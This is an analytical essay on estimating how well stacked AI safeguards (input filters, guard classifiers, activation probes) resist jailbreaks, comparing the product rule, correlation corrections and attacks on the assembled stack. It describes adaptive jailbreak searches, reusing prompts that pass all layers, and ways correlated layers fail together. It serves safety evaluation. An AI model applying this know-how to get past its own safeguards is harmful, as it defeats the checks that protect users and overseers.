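# Estimating the combined protection of AI safeguards from figures measured under different attacks

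## The case for multiplying the layers' failure rates

AI developers often protect a model with several safeguards at once, such as a filter on what users send and a classifier that checks the model's replies. Each safeguard is a layer, and the layers together form a stack, which an attack beats only if every layer lets it through. An attempt that gets past a layer or a whole stack and obtains a harmful response is a breach. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, that end in a breach, and the rate that remains with the safeguards in place is the residual risk. Testers usually measure each layer on its own, which gives a per-layer figure but not the residual risk of the stack. The simplest way to estimate that risk is the product rule, which multiplies the per-layer figures.

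### From the chain rule to a plain product

Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts against a stack of two layers, an input filter followed by a guard classifier (a second model that labels text as harmful or harmless). If the filter admits 200 attempts and the classifier admits 20 of those, the stack's residual risk is 20 in 1,000, or 2 per cent. How the classifier would have labelled the 800 blocked attempts doesn't affect this figure. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that both layers fail equals the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails on inputs that passed the first. A third layer adds a third factor, its failure rate on inputs that passed the first two. The rule holds for any layers, in any order, under any attack.

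Per-layer figures seldom come in the form that the chain rule needs. A developer who tests the classifier alone measures its failure rate over all attack inputs, say 10 per cent, not its rate over the inputs that the filter lets through. The product rule uses the first rate in place of the second, so if the filter lets through 20 per cent of inputs, the estimate for the stack is 2 per cent. This is exact if the layers are independent, meaning that passing the filter carries no information about an input's chances with the classifier. Suppose instead that the filter lets through 200 of 1,000 attempts, and that the classifier admits 80 of those 200 but only 20 of the other 800. The classifier's overall rate is still 10 per cent, but the stack admits 8 per cent of attempts, four times the product (author's own working).

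Multiplying the failure rates gives a safe upper figure if the classifier does no worse on inputs that passed the filter than on attack inputs in general, which is a weaker condition than full independence. For two layers facing the same inputs, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives the residual risk as the product plus a term that depends on failure correlation, a measure of how far the layers tend to fail on the same inputs, so the plain product is the case of zero correlation. With three or more layers, zero correlation between every pair is not enough. Suppose three layers each admit half of all inputs, and the third admits an input exactly when the first two agree on it. No pair is correlated, yet a quarter of the inputs pass all three layers, where the product rule gives an eighth (author's own working). The assumption has to be mutual independence,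 as stated in *SAGE* (2026), a design for layered guardrails. *SAGE* proves that the chance that all layers miss is no greater than the miss rate of any one layer, without any assumption, and no greater than the product if the layers are mutually independent. The same passage calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact".

### The arithmetic as its users give it

Multiplying the layers' failure rates is appealing because the product shrinks quickly as layers are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this to alignment techniques, meaning methods such as training on human feedback that are supposed to keep an AI system from causing harm. One technique with a failure probability of 0.01 leaves a risk of 0.01. Ten techniques that each have a failure probability of 0.1 leave a risk of 0.0000000001, a hundred million times lower,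 if they fail independently and harm requires that all ten fail. Dung and Mai take this as the reason why extremely high safety usually needs several redundant protections. They also note that if the ten techniques fail in exactly the same conditions, the risk stays at 0.1, which is worse than with the single technique. The same per-layer failure rates can therefore give combined risks that differ by nine orders of magnitude.

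*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives a fuller worked example. Its writers complain that everyone recommends layers but nobody puts a value on one. They consider an insurer's assistant that answers a claims officer's questions from policy documents and claim notes. They give each layer a stated chance of stopping each class of request, then multiply the layers' chances of missing it. One class is direct prompt injection, in which the user writes text meant to override the model's instructions. The model refuses 60 per cent of these requests, the input classifier stops 70 per cent and the output filter stops 50 per cent. The share that gets through therefore falls from 40 per cent with the model alone to 6.0 per cent with all three layers.

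An indirect injection arrives inside a document that the assistant retrieves, which the input classifier does not check. The share of these attacks that succeed falls from 80 per cent with the model alone to 76 per cent with the input classifier, 42 per cent with the output classifier and 4.2 per cent with a quarantine. In the quarantine, a model without any permissions reads the untrusted documents and passes a structured summary to a second model that holds the tools. Attempts to retrieve someone else's file without authorisation always get past the model and both classifiers, and only access control on the documents reduces their success rate, to 2 per cent. The input and output classifiers also wrongly refuse 4.9 per cent of legitimate requests.

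Darapaneni and colleagues present these rates as illustrative parameters, not measurements. Their simulation of 2,000 requests per class agrees with the formula to within 1.5 percentage points, but this checks only the arithmetic and does not test the independence assumption. They also list ways in which the assumption fails. Layers built from the same model family fail together, as do layers that cannot parse the same language, such as Telugu written in Latin script. An attack that gets through the channel between the quarantine's two models reduces that design to a single layer. They still call the product of the failure rates the right starting point, because it shows which attacks face only one effective control and which face none.

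That defence is good, but it depends on treating each class of attack separately. Suppose half of all attempts are direct injections and half indirect. Multiplying within each class and then averaging gives a residual of 24 per cent for the model and the two classifiers. Averaging each layer's rate over the mixture and then multiplying gives about 20 per cent (author's own working). The second figure is too low, even though the layers are independent within each class.

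The smallest published figure of this kind is in *CivicShield* (2026), which describes a seven-layer design for government chatbots. For a crescendo attack, which escalates gradually over many turns, the paper multiplies the bypass rates of four layers: 0.30 for a filter on meaning, 0.15 for a monitor of the conversation's course, 0.20 for anomaly detection and 0.05 for human review. This gives a combined bypass rate of 0.045 per cent, compared with more than 90 per cent for a single-layer defence. The four rates are estimates "based on the literature". *CivicShield* also warns that the first three layers all depend on meaning and may fail together, and then applies a correction for this.

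The fourth factor, the human reviewers' 5 per cent miss rate, has a separate problem. It rests on the claim that reviewers catch most *flagged* cases, but in this design the conversation monitor and the anomaly detector help decide which conversations reach a reviewer. The chain rule requires the reviewers' miss rate on conversations that got past those two layers, many of which no reviewer would open. Without the human factor, the product is 0.9 per cent, twenty times higher (author's own working).

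Other sources state the rule without numbers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for preventing unlawful acts by AI systems, multiplies the failure rates of safeguards that are independent. It acknowledges that correlated failures reduce the benefit, so it spreads its safeguards over different mechanisms, models and organisations. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggested "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", comparing them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, but described them as unlikely to suffice on their own. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, people who recommend stacking safeguards generally infer independence from how different the mechanisms look, without estimating it.

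If the layers fail independently, the gain from combining them is very large, and it matters most when there are many attackers. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates the chance that at least one of N independent attempts gets past n defences, each failing with probability p, as 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ. Five attempts against ten defences that each fail 43 per cent of the time have about a 0.1 per cent chance of success. To hold that chance steady while attempts grow a millionfold, the defender needs seventeen more defences with the same failure rate, or six more that each fail only 10 per cent of the time (author's own working). Linear growth in the number of defences is therefore enough to keep up with exponential growth in attempts. Using the same p for every defence is cautious, since unequal failure rates with the same average have a smaller product.

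### A case where the product holds against every attacker

All of these calculations assume that the layers fail independently across inputs, but the attacker chooses the inputs. Multiplying the failure rates is safe against any attacker if the independence comes instead from random draws that the defender makes and keeps secret.

Suppose each layer makes a new secret random draw for every attempt, independently of the other layers. For a given harmful input, let the probability that a layer admits it depend only on that layer's draw, and let eᵢ be the highest such probability for layer i over all harmful inputs. Then a single attempt passes all n layers with probability at most e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ.

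The following proof is the author's own working. The attacker may pick an input with full knowledge of the design and of every earlier attempt, but without knowledge of the present draws. Once the input is fixed, the first layer admits it with probability at most e₁. Whether it does depends only on the first layer's draw, which carries no information about the second layer's draw. So if the first layer admits the input, the second still admits it with probability at most e₂. The same reasoning applies to each further layer, so by the chain rule, the probability that every layer admits the input is at most the product of these bounds. Since this holds for every input, it also holds for any strategy of choosing among inputs. The bound still holds if a layer rewrites the input before passing it on, because e₂ already covers every harmful input that the second layer could receive.

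This argument works without measuring the correlation between the layers' failures, provided that e is a layer's failure rate on its worst input rather than its average over a test set.

Computer security has working examples. Programs in languages such as C can contain flaws that let an over-long input overflow the memory reserved for it and overwrite the return address, which stores the location where the program will continue. A stack canary is a random value placed in front of the return address. The overflow overwrites the canary too, and the program halts if the value has changed. Address space layout randomisation shuffles the positions of code and data in memory, so an attacker who does overwrite the return address has to guess where anything useful is.

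*Reasoning about Probabilistic Defense Mechanisms against Remote Attacks* (Ochoa, Banescu and colleagues, 2017) proves a bound for each protection. An attacker guesses a canary of n random bits with probability at most 1/2ⁿ. When an m-bit key randomises the layout, the attacker hits a valid address with probability at most the number of valid addresses divided by 2ᵐ. An attack on a program with both protections has to guess right twice, against independent keys, so the bound for the pair is the product of the two. With 32 bits for each key and 2¹⁶ valid addresses, the number that Ochoa and colleagues assume, one attempt succeeds against the canary at most once in 4.3 billion, against the randomised layout at most once in 65,536, and against both at most once in about 280 trillion (author's own working). These bounds hold even if the attacker knows the program. An earlier paper by three of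 the same researchers, *The Meaning of Attack-Resistant Systems* (Ganesh, Banescu and Ochoa, 2015), also gives the attacker the source code and makes the protection depend entirely on a secret random seed, as encryption depends on its key.

Having two secret keys does not guarantee that the failure rates multiply, however. The theorem also requires each layer to be able to reject an input on its own. Ochoa and colleagues find that adding PointGuard, which encrypts the addresses that a program keeps in memory, to address randomisation gains nothing. Both force the attacker to guess a valid address, and the program tests that guess only once. On a 64-bit machine, for an attacker who makes 2²⁵ attempts, their bound is 2⁻⁸⁷ for a canary with address randomisation and 2⁻²³ for PointGuard with address randomisation.

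### What repeated attempts do to the bound

The product bounds the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If the defender draws new keys for every attempt, the attacker learns nothing from failures about the next draw, and the probability that at least one of q attempts succeeds is at most q times the product. Lohn's formula applies to this case, and even here modest layers give limited protection against many attempts. Three layers with worst-input failure rates of 1 per cent give a bound of one in a million per attempt. Over a million attempts, the tighter bound 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 is about 63 per cent (author's own working).

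Real canaries often keep their value from one attempt to the next. This alone helps an attacker little, since each wrong guess rules out only one value. But an attacker can also overwrite just the first byte of the canary, see whether the program crashes, and move on to the second byte once the first is right. Ochoa and colleagues calculate that this cuts the search from 2³² possibilities to 2⁸ for each of four bytes, or 1,024 guesses at most. It also lets the attacker break the layers one at a time, learning the whole canary before touching the return address. With 2¹⁶ valid addresses in a 32-bit space, finding a valid address then takes about 65,000 attempts. The attempts for the two layers therefore add up to roughly 67,000, instead of multiplying to hundreds of trillions (author's own working).

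Lohn derives the same loss of protection in general form. If a defence stays broken once an attacker has beaten it, the expected number of failed attempts before all n defences fall is n(1 − p)/p, where p is the chance that an attempt beats a given defence. This number grows in proportion to n. For the ten weak defences above it is about 13, against some 4,600 if each attempt had to beat all ten afresh (author's own working). Detecting attackers can restore much of the lost protection. Lohn considers 100,000 separate attackers who each need to beat a defence only once, facing 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break. If every attempt has a 5 per cent chance of being detected, the chance that any attacker gets through is below 5 per cent. Lohn assumes that the defender removes a detected attacker and repairs every defence that the attacker had broken. For a firewall or a password,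 this repair is roughly equivalent to giving a canary a new key.

### Why a deterministic classifier falls outside the proof

A guard classifier with fixed weights and a fixed threshold returns the same verdict on the same input every time, so its failure probability on any particular input is either 0 or 1. A per-layer failure rate of 3 per cent means that 3 in 100 of the tested inputs always pass. The classifier's worst-input rate, e, is therefore 1, as it is for any measured rate above zero, and further testing cannot lower it. The bound for a stack of such classifiers is 1 × 1 × … × 1, or 1, which excludes no combined failure rate.

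Even if the product rule were exactly right on average, it would not measure the risk from an attacker who reuses a successful input. Suppose two deterministic classifiers each admit 3 per cent of 10,000 harmful inputs, and their failures are independent. The product rule correctly gives 9 inputs that pass both. An attacker who finds one of the 9 can send it again and succeed every time (author's own working). Ganesh and colleagues make a related point about memory protections: an attacker could eventually reverse engineer a transformation that has no randomness in it.

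Adding randomness to a classifier does not by itself make the theorem useful. The guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that an exponentially large space of random choices need not make attacks exponentially harder, since an attacker can often construct an input that succeeds under most of the choices. The theorem still applies to such a layer, but with an e close to 1. A canary is different because no input does well against most keys. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that randomness can directly increase a defence's vulnerability to an attacker who keeps trying. A deterministic layer that rejects an input will always reject it, but a randomised layer that admits the same input a tenth of the time has a 90 per cent chance of admitting it at least once in 22 tries (author's own working).

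For most AI safeguards, the product of the layers' failure rates can only describe how they perform on a fixed set of inputs that nobody is steering towards their gaps. On such inputs, it can be close to the true combined rate. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a rule-based layer and a model judge with no attacker adapting to either. The product predicted that together they would miss 1.4 per cent of dangerous agent actions, and they missed 1.3 per cent.

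## The case for correcting the product for shared failures

Backup parts can fail together, so engineers who build redundant systems usually multiply the failure rates and then add a term for shared failures. On this view, the product is a first approximation, and the main task is to estimate how far the joint failure rate exceeds it.

### An exact correction for two layers

If two layers face the same inputs, the correction is exact. Let p₁ and p₂ be the layers' failure rates and φ (phi) their failure correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the probability that both layers fail as

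p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

This is the definition of correlation, rearranged. Each input scores 1 if it breaches a layer and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance of an input's scores on two layers is the rate at which both equal 1, minus the product of the separate rates. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives φ.

Suppose each layer fails on 1 per cent of inputs and φ is 0.3. The product is 0.0001 and the added term is 0.3 × 0.0099, or 0.00297. The layers therefore fail together at a rate of 0.00307, about 31 times the product (author's own working). The second layer still cuts the risk to about a third, but the product rule implies a cut to a hundredth.

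The same correlation matters much less for weak layers. A φ of 0.3 raises the joint failure rate from 0.01 to 0.037 when each layer fails 10 per cent of the time, but only from 0.09 to 0.153 when each fails 30 per cent of the time. For two layers with the same failure rate p, the joint rate is 1 + φ(1 − p)/p times the product, so as developers improve their layers, the product understates the joint rate by a larger factor unless the correlation falls too. The product can also understate the joint rate by much more than it can overstate it. For two layers that each fail 1 per cent of the time, it can overstate the joint rate by at most 0.0001, since the joint rate can't be negative, but it can understate it by up to 0.0099 (author's own working).

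A single value of φ is hard to interpret if the layers differ in strength. If one layer fails on 1 per cent of inputs and the other on 30 per cent, φ cannot exceed about 0.15. At that maximum, every input that breaches the stronger layer also breaches the weaker one, so the weaker layer adds no protection (author's own working). Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore warn against comparing φ across pairs with different failure rates without normalising it first. They also note that the identity describes layers that act in parallel on the same input. In a deployed stack, a layer that alters the prompt changes what the next layer receives.

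### Why separately built layers fail together

The identity needs a value for φ but doesn't imply that it is above zero. Software reliability research in the 1980s gave a reason to expect that it is. The research studied N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification and the system takes the majority answer. The idea dates from 1978, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying it again now that language models have made extra versions easy to produce. It borrows from hardware, where duplicate parts wear out at different times, but programs fail because of design mistakes rather than wear.

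Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled programmers who work entirely separately. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of the programmer population whose program would fail on x. In the model, the developer picks programmers from this population at random and independently, so two versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this probability equals the square of the average failure rate, plus the variance of θ.

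The variance is the correction term, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, apart from a set with probability zero. If some inputs are harder than others, programmers who never speak to each other will therefore write programs that fail together more often than the product predicts. Eckhardt and Lee stress that choosing the versions independently does not make their failures independent.

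The model also applies to safeguards if θ(x) is taken as the probability that a layer of a given kind fails on x. An N-version system fails when a majority of its versions fail, but a stack of safeguards fails only when every layer fails, so the joint failure rate of n layers is the average of θ(x)ⁿ over x.

Suppose that nine tenths of inputs defeat each layer with probability 0.001 and the remaining tenth with probability 0.5. Each layer's overall failure rate is 0.0509, so the product for two layers is 0.0026. Both layers actually fail together at a rate of 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.5², or 0.025, which is nearly ten times higher. φ is about 0.46, even though the two layers fail independently within each group of inputs. With three layers the joint rate is 0.0125, about 95 times the product. The third layer only halves the risk because nearly all the inputs that get past the first two come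 from the harder tenth (author's own working).

### The Knight-Leveson experiment

Eckhardt and Lee had no data from which to estimate how difficulty varies when they published their model. Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and accepted a version only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 versions on another million random cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

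Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if versions failed independently (author's calculation from the published test statistic). In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

The correlation varied too widely between pairs for a single correction factor to suit them all. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed 936 times. Version 20 failed in every case where version 8 did. The product predicts 0.3 shared failures in a million cases, which is too low by a factor of about 1,000. The φ for this pair is only 0.59, but that is the highest value its two failure rates allow. Versions 6 and 22, by contrast, failed together 15 times, against 11 expected under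 independence (author's own working).

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and several seem to come from parts of the problem that are hard. Some programmers checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds its numbers. Programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times.

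Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to the small problem they used, and they acknowledge that critics may object to their use of student programmers. They suggest that redundancy might still achieve the required reliability with more versions, if builders predict that reliability from Eckhardt and Lee's model instead of from the product. A defender of corrected estimates would take the same position on AI safeguards.

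### Layers that find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee draw every version from the same population, so their correction cannot be negative. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller removed this restriction in 1989. In their model, each method of developing a version has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the joint failure rate is the average of θ_A × θ_B. The correction is then the covariance of the two functions, which is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

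Suppose there are two equally common kinds of input. Layer A fails on the first kind with probability 0.19 and on the second with probability 0.01, and layer B's rates are reversed. Each layer has an overall failure rate of 0.10, so the product is 0.01, but both layers fail together at a rate of only 0.0019. If both layers had the 0.19 failure rate on the same kind, the joint rate would be 0.0181 (author's own working).

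This gives a good theoretical reason to combine unlike safeguards. But the gain depends on whether the safeguards tend to fail on different inputs, and they may not, even if they work in different ways. For example, a filter that measures how unusual a text is and a classifier based on the text's meaning might both be unreliable in the same rare language.

Improving the layers can also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the difficulty models to versions that change through debugging, and examines the trade-off between making each version more reliable and possibly making the versions less diverse. A developer who retrains every layer on the same past attacks may face a similar trade-off.

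### The beta factor

A developer without a difficulty function can use a cruder correction, the beta factor. This factor, β, is the fraction of each part's failures that come from a common cause, which defeats every redundant part at once. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed from such a cause, when a single vibration mode affected all three parts of a redundant system. The beta-factor model treats the remaining failures as independent. For two equal layers with a low failure rate p, the joint rate is roughly βp + ((1 − β)p)².

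With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, common causes contribute 0.001 and independent coincidences contribute 0.000081. The total of 0.00108 is about 11 times the product. Adding a third layer reduces the total only to about 0.001, whereas the product rule gives 0.000001. The joint rate cannot fall below βp, so a developer with two layers gains almost nothing by adding more and has to remove common causes instead. For rare failures, β has nearly the same effect as φ. Setting β to 0.3 gives 0.00305, while setting φ to 0.3 in the identity gives 0.00307 (author's own working).

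*CivicShield* takes the beta factor, the share of failures that have a common cause, from IEC 61508, an engineering standard for the safety of electronic control systems. It puts the factor at no more than 0.15 for layers that come from different technical fields. The figure rests on the paper's own list of eight attack families, about one of which works regardless of how a layer detects attacks. A value near one in eight would be reasonable if every family were equally common and equally successful, but an attacker can use that one family exclusively, and then nearly every failure has a common cause. In hardware the share depends mainly on the equipment and its surroundings, but for a safeguard it also depends on what attackers choose to send.

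### *CivicShield*'s correction

*CivicShield* also applies a correction to its four-layer estimate for crescendo attacks, the product of 0.30, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.05. It moves the estimate from the product towards the rate of the worst layer as a correlation factor ρ rises from 0 to 1:

combined rate = (product)^(1 − ρ) × (worst layer's rate)^ρ.

The paper describes this formula as a heuristic. It interpolates between two numbers, so ρ is not the φ of the two-layer identity, and a measured φ cannot simply be substituted for ρ. The published results are also higher than the formula's result if the worst layer is the one with a bypass rate of 0.30.

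| Correlation factor ρ | Published combined rate | Rate from the formula (author's own working) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.7 | 8.2% | 4.3% |

Using the human reviewers' 5 per cent as the worst layer's rate makes the mismatch larger. The published 8.2 per cent is also impossible if all four bypass rates are right, because a stack can't fail more often than its strongest layer on the same inputs, and that layer's rate is 5 per cent. At full correlation the formula gives 30 per cent, the weakest layer's rate, instead of the correct limit of 5 per cent. The human reviewers' rate applies only to flagged conversations, and without it the limit is 15 per cent, so 8.2 per cent is possible.

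These errors make the table's estimates more conservative, which is the better direction for a safety estimate to err. The published estimate also depends heavily on the correlation, rising 180-fold in the table as ρ goes from 0 to 0.7. *CivicShield* acknowledges that its value for ρ is an estimate and calls for measurements of how often the layers fail together.

A second correction in *CivicShield* can understate the combined failure rate. It is a claimed upper bound, equal to the product times an exponential factor that depends on how much information the layers' inputs share. Two identical layers that share all their information and each fail 1 per cent of the time also fail together 1 per cent of the time, which is 100 times the product. The claimed bound allows only 1.01 times the product, so it cannot be correct (author's own working). The paper's appendix is more realistic, with maximum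 failure correlations of 0.22 to 0.39 between layers from different fields. Under the identity, two layers with 1 per cent failure rates and those correlations would fail together at 23 to 40 times the product (author's own working).

### Three or more layers

The two-layer identity cannot be extended to larger stacks using only pairwise correlations. Suppose 1,000 inputs go to three layers, each layer fails on 100 of them, and every pair of layers shares exactly 20 failures. If the three pairs share different sets of 20 inputs, no input defeats all three layers. If they share the same 20, 2 per cent of inputs get through the whole stack. The product rule gives 0.1 per cent. Each layer's failure rate and the pairwise φ of 0.11 are the same in both cases, but the stack's failure rate can be anything from zero to 20 times the product (author's own working).

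*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives the general result, which it presents as a classical fact about probability. Two groups of three or more models can have identical error rates and pairwise correlations but differ in how often every model is wrong. Eckhardt and Lee raised a related doubt in 1985. They criticised an earlier model for building its joint failure rates out of pairwise ones, and questioned whether a single correlation coefficient could capture failures whose probability varies with the input.

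Chen also measured the gap, but for models answering questions rather than safeguards under attack. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 language models in the study were wrong on 17, a rate of 0.052. Chen then fitted a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that represents each model's errors by a hidden bell-curve variable and links those variables through their pairwise correlations. It predicted a rate of 0.023. Chen attributes the excess to problems that cause every model to fail at once, which is the same structure as the common causes in the beta factor.

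All the models failed together on only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.030 and 0.081. The gap also depends on the number of models. With a simpler copula that uses only the average correlation, there was no gap for two models, and it grew steadily to a factor of about 2.5 for all 67. If safeguards behaved like Chen's models, which nobody has shown, the gap for a stack of three to seven layers would be towards the low end of that range. The form of the test mattered more than the statistics. When Chen gave the models 79 science questions as multiple choice, at least one model answered each question correctly, but when the options were removed, all the models failed on the same ten questions.

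Using the wrong correlation can also introduce an error far larger than the gap. A copula requires the correlation between the hidden variables, which is usually larger than φ, the correlation calculated from yes-or-no records. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used φ instead, which made the 2.5-fold gap look 32-fold. A developer who has records of every layer on the same inputs can avoid both problems by counting the inputs that defeat all the layers.

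### When an opponent chooses the inputs

The difficulty models average over a fixed distribution of inputs, which Eckhardt and Lee call the usage distribution. They assume that each input arrives independently of the others. These assumptions are reasonable for a program that processes radar data, but not for a safeguard under attack, because an attacker looks for inputs on which it fails. Littlewood and Strigini extended the models to security in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004), where, as Alotaibi and Ahmed describe it, the adversary is the common cause of failure.

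In the earlier example, one tenth of inputs defeated each of two layers half the time, and the layers failed together at a rate of 0.025. If an attacker sends only inputs from that hard tenth, the joint rate rises to 0.25, which is ten times the corrected estimate and almost 100 times the product of the original failure rates. A higher φ would not have covered the difference, because with the original failure rates of 0.0509, even a φ of 1 gives a joint rate of only 0.0509. Within the hard tenth, φ is zero because all the inputs are equally hard, and the product of the new failure rates, 0.5 × 0.5, is exactly right (author's own working). The corrected estimate is too low because it uses the original failure rates, which the attacker has changed.

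Layers with opposite difficulties protect better against such an attacker. In the example of layers A and B, the joint rate is 0.0019 whichever kind of input the attacker sends, although the attacker may still find particular inputs of one kind that defeat both layers.

The correction therefore works best where someone has measured the failure rates and the correlation on the inputs that attackers use, as Alotaibi and Ahmed later tried to do for seven AI safeguards. It cannot fix per-layer figures that come from different attacks. Suppose one attack breaches a filter 2 per cent of the time and another breaches a classifier 3 per cent of the time. Neither test shows what both layers do with the same input, so φ cannot be calculated. One can still correlate the results by harmful goal, but Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that this correlation describes which goals an attacker can get past each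 layer when using a different prompt for each layer. Assuming the highest possible φ doesn't make the estimate safe either, because the filter's failure rate under the attack on the classifier remains unknown.

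## The case for measuring only the assembled stack

The product rule and its corrections both produce a composition estimate, a figure for the stack calculated from tests of its layers. A third view is that no such calculation can replace an attack on the stack itself. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that "a stack whose members were each evaluated alone has no measured robustness". They mean that nobody has measured how strong the stack is, and it may still turn out to be strong. They also think single layers are worth testing, because such tests take few resources and show which layers do anything at all, but they object to turning the results into a figure for the stack.

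### An early test on image classifiers

The argument goes back to work on image classifiers that predates safeguard stacks for language models. Researchers had found that changing a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel it. Many proposed defences proved weak on their own, and He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak ones add up to a strong one. Their attacker knew the model and every defence. They measured a defence's strength by distortion, the distance between the altered picture and the original, since a stronger defence forces the attacker to make larger changes.

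One of the combinations had parts chosen to complement each other. Reducing the number of colours removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. On pictures of handwritten digits, the attack needed an average distortion of 3.86 to beat the colour reduction alone and 4.76 to beat the combination. On small colour photographs, it needed 0.945 for the colour reduction alone but only 0.601 for the combination. These are the smallest distortions the search found, which may not be the smallest possible, so the drop doesn't prove that adding smoothing did harm.

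He and colleagues also combined three detectors that different teams had designed separately. An attack on this combination succeeded only if all three detectors missed it. The distortion needed rose from 0.11 without any detector to 0.18, which was still imperceptible. Pictures made to fool one detector often fooled the others too, but those made against one of the three fooled the other two only 21 and 18 per cent of the time. The combination would therefore have caught at least 82 per cent of those pictures (author's own working), yet an attack optimised against all three detectors at once got past it.

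*ATHENA* (2020) was more hopeful about combining weak defences. It accepted that two or three are unlikely to cover every kind of attacker, but proposed that the members of a large and varied set could complement each other. Its design trains each classifier on a differently transformed copy of the data and combines their outputs, for example by majority vote. The results for two or three defences therefore don't show what a much larger set could do. Neither paper tested safeguards for language models, so their numbers are only of historical interest. But the difference between replaying old attacks and optimising a new one against the whole combination matters just as much for those safeguards.

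### Three different quantities

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that a test of layered safeguards might measure:

- whether the same harmful goals are reachable past each layer, if the attacker may write a new prompt for each one
- whether two layers fail on the same input
- what an attacker achieves against the whole pipeline.

One composition estimate, the intersection estimate, uses the first quantity. It is the share of harmful goals on which separate attacks breached every layer. The identity with φ requires the second quantity. Only the third is the stack's residual risk under the attack in question.

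A small example shows that none of the three measurements determines another. Suppose a tester has 100 harmful goals and two layers, A and B. The tester attacks each layer separately, producing 200 final prompts, one for each goal and layer. They then run all 200 prompts past both layers, and finally attack the assembled stack. The table gives four possible outcomes (author's own working).

| What is true of the layers | Goals breached past both layers separately | Final prompts that pass both layers | Goals breached in the assembled stack |
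|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt can pass both A and B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts that pass both exist, but the separate searches never found them | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Every successful prompt passes both, but the two searches succeeded on different halves of the goals | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Prompts found against A also pass B, but in the stack A rewrites what it admits and B catches the rewritten text | 100% | 50% | 0% |

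A tester who never attacks the assembled stack can't tell the first outcome from the second. Someone testing A alone stops after finding a prompt that gets past A and has no reason to look for one that also gets past B, but an attacker who faces both layers does.

In the third outcome, the intersection estimate is zero although the stack fails on every goal. Each search missed half of the goals by chance, and an attacker could breach all 100 by reusing the prompts that the two searches found. The fourth outcome has the same rate of shared failure on the tested prompts, but the stack stops everything because B receives different text when A is placed in front of it.

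The quantities are easy to confuse in words. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work measured the first quantity but described defences that "fail on the same inputs", even though each defence had received different inputs.

### How Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested two language models that anyone can download. Attacks succeed easily against Vicuna-7B, while Llama-2-7b-chat refuses far more readily. For harmful goals, they used the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. To measure false refusals, in which the model or a safeguard turns away a harmless request, they added 100 harmless requests matched to the harmful ones and 400 more from a separate collection. They placed seven layers around each model, in the order below, and any one of them could stop an attack.

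| Layer | How it works |
|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts containing text that the target model finds improbable |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks prompts with unusual surface features, without using a model |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads the target's activations midway through the network and classifies the prompt |
| Early-layer probe | Does the same nearer the input |
| Guard classifier | A separate model with 8 billion parameters judges both prompt and response |
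| Refusal-priming prompt | A fixed instruction makes the target more likely to refuse |
| Perturbation aggregator | Sends the target four copies of the prompt with a tenth of the characters changed, and follows the majority of its responses |

They set every layer that has a threshold to block about 1 per cent of 805 ordinary instructions from another source.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used two families of attack to search for prompts. A genetic search repeatedly recombined sentences, favouring the combinations that came closest to working, and a language model read the target's reply and rewrote its own prompt. The genetic search had a median of 720 candidate prompts per goal, and the language model had 24. This difference could explain a worse result for the language model, but not a better one. For comparison, they also sent the harmful requests both unchanged and with a single fixed suffix.

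Both searches took account of the layer they were attacking and could return only prompts that the layer let through. Each search against a layer also started from the final prompts of an earlier search against the unprotected model, so its prompts came from more total searching than those of the unprotected run. The measured attack success rate can therefore be higher with a layer than without one, even if the layer didn't make the model easier to attack.

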